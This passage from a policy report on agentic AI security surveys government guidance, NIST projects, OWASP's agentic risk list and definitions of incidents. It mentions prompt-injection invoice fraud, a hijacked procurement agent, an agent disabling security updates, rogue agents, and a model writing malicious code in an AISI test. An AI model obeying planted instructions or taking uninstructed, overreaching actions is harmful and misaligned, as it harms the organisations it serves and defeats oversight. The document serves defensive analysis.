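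The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls for combining "deterministic controls" with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. This recommendation deserves more weight because the Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading model developers, who would benefit if customers trusted models to defend themselves. The response also reports significant gaps in guidance on how to give agents access to tools and how groups of agents should interact securely.

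### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, is the closest thing to an official answer. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies reject a separate discipline, as summaries of the guidance often report. They tell organisations to handle AI security within "established cyber security frameworks", because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems", and recommend aligning agent risks with an organisation's "existing security model and risk posture".

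This advice is about how an organisation should arrange its work. The agencies want one set of rules and one view of risk, so that nobody overlooks the connections between an agent and everything around it. But they also write that rules designed for people don't always transfer to agents, and that current threat frameworks may miss some attacks unique to agents.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only when the agent starts. Behaviour risks cover agents that reach a goal in an unwanted way, such as keeping a server running by disabling the security updates that would restart it. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent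 or decision caused a result.

Zero trust deals directly with the first category and much of the second. It can limit the damage from the other three, but an access rule doesn't explain why a group of agents repeated one another's mistake. For structural risks, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. They consider analysing each component alone insufficient, which fits the results of the sepsis experiment.

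One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice fraud. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy. Least privilege would remove much of the danger because the procurement agent has too much access, whereas the invoice agent has only the permissions its job requires.

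The controls in the guidance go well beyond common zero trust practice. A central policy decision point should check every request, and agents should give fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call. Organisations should also require attestation, compare an agent's current goals with an approved baseline, and use a second agent to check new tasks against policy. These controls include versions of intent verification, behavioural bounds and proof of action, which the guidance treats as part of existing frameworks. If existing frameworks can include all of these, the decision to keep them does not settle how different agent security is.

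The agencies also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" until practices and standards mature. At most companies, an agent that pays 8,400 euros without approval would break this advice. So although the agencies are confident in existing frameworks, they also recommend avoiding the cases experts disagree about.

### NIST's agent projects up to December 2026

NIST has started several projects on agents but has so far published mostly questions, outlines and drafts. The newer titles use "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026, requires US agencies to use that term, or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't limit the guidance to more powerful systems.

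NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the broadest project in February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. NIST says it is meant to encourage adoption and maintain US leadership as well as improve security. The announcement does not commit NIST to a separate framework for agents.

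The control overlays are more specific. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adjusts those that suit a particular technology. For an invoice agent, an overlay might take a general control on separating duties and specify that the agent can't both change a bank account and pay it. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In late October, more than a year after the concept paper, the only outline available was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and doesn't act through tools.

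The agent identity project began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which NIST asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing identity standards might have to change. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the consultation drew over 600 responses. The programme for his talk on November 10 still listed the demonstration project expected to follow as "planned".

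NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post drawing on those responses, takes a middle position. Many of the problems "are not new": people share their passwords with agents, developers leave access keys in files, and companies grant broad permissions because it is quicker. But agents also create new identity problems, which NIST expects to solve by building on existing standards.

Some of that work has begun. The Transaction Tokens specification would carry information about a user's authority along a chain of agents, so that the authority can shrink at each step. Another specification, AuthZEN, gives applications a common way to consult an outside policy decision point. Google's Beyond Zero paper asked the industry to make such access standard.

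Better identity controls would not solve the invoice fraud, because the agent's credential was valid. A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does". NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting a weakness or finding abandoned credentials. In October it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

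Research on attacks has moved closer to treating agents separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft update of NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, appeared on November 9 and is open for comment until December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agents and has a new index for them.

### OWASP's separate list

OWASP, the non-profit that promotes least agency, has gone further than NIST in separating agents from other software. It has long published a list of the ten main security risks for web applications, and later added one for applications built on language models. It also has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. The table pairs each entry in that list with a similar older problem.

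| OWASP's agentic risk | What it means | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hostile input changes what the agent pursues | Confused deputy |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Misuse of legitimate access |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or inherited authority | Broken access control |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, add-on or model contains something hostile | Software supply-chain attack |
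| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an attacker has shaped | Code injection |
| Memory and context poisoning | False text in stored notes affects later work | Corrupted data |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Spoofed network traffic |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Chain failures in complex systems |
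| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person accepts a harmful proposal because an agent makes it | Social engineering |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended role | Insider threat |

The invoice fraud involves at least the first two. Every entry resembles an older threat, which supports those who see agent security as an extension. But the defenses against the older threats don't always work against the new ones. Encryption and authentication work well for messages between agents, but a rogue agent isn't deterred by the measures usually used against a disloyal employee.

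OWASP's separate list for AI agents is useful to teams testing agents, but it is weak evidence that agent security is a separate discipline. OWASP also keeps lists for mobile apps and APIs, and the people who work on these generally regard securing them as part of application security.

### When an authorised agent causes harm

Agents have exposed a more basic problem in the definition of a security incident. The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines an incident partly as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority". NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, builds on the same idea. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST these definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

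Docusign's filing gives the example of an agent that commits a company to a $1 million renewal without a human checkpoint. Nobody broke in, and the agent may have had permission to sign. Under a definition based on missing authority, the security team might conclude that it had nothing to investigate.

The act also counts violations of security policy as incidents, which narrows the gap. A company that forbids agents to make new commitments could therefore classify the renewal as an incident. The difficulty is greatest when an agent does something nobody thought to forbid.

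*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action.

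Under that last condition, the invoice fraud isn't a control incident, because the attacker's hidden text directed the agent. The table compares the two definitions as if the act's wording applied to every organisation.

| Case | Incident under the 2014 act | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice fraud | Yes, because the attacker had no authority to redirect the payment | No, because an attacker directed the agent |
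| A contract renewal that nobody requested | Only if it broke the law or a policy | Probably, if it was significant and outside the agent's task |
| Mythos 5's malicious code in the AISI test | Yes for the targeted project, less clearly for AISI | Yes, because the limits it broke could be implicit |
| The team of agents whose program missed sepsis cases | Probably not | Probably not, because the agents mainly failed to act |

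Together, the definitions cover hijacked agents and agents that overreach without an attacker. They leave out harm from agents neglecting a problem, though such harm is some of the best evidence for a separate field. They could also be awkward to apply in the first hours after a bad payment, when staff don't yet know whether the agent read a planted instruction or acted unprompted. A company would do better to start the same response in both cases and classify the incident later.

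The document extends existing practice. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents, and link them to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also help companies that deploy such agents. They include testing the monitors and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

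NIST may also update SP 800-61. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST lists this update among the main areas for future work.

### Tests, jobs and shared controls

A separate field also needs reliable tests and trained people, and official bodies have found it easier to list threats to agents than to provide either. NIST staff have published research on testing whether attackers can hijack agents. Google asked NIST for benchmarks made for agents. Princeton researchers asked for standard ways to evaluate reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that are between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. Even GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% resistance to indirect prompt injection is below that range, although resistance to injection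 is a narrower measure than reliability.

The six agencies write that current testing methods only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. They say the resulting gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This is a reason to invest in specialised tests, but it also means that specialists can't yet offer companies the assurance that an established field would.

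Specialist jobs are appearing inside general security organisations. The National Security Agency has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and NIST has a centre for AI standards. Both helped write the October practices with CISA, which covers cybersecurity in general. The six agencies advise other organisations to improve AI literacy among their existing staff.

Agent security overlaps most with existing security practice in its controls. Commenters repeatedly recommended least privilege, isolation, monitoring and human approval for consequential actions, all of which predate AI agents. If NIST completes its overlays as planned, auditors will start from the same catalogue of controls for an invoice agent as for a payroll system.
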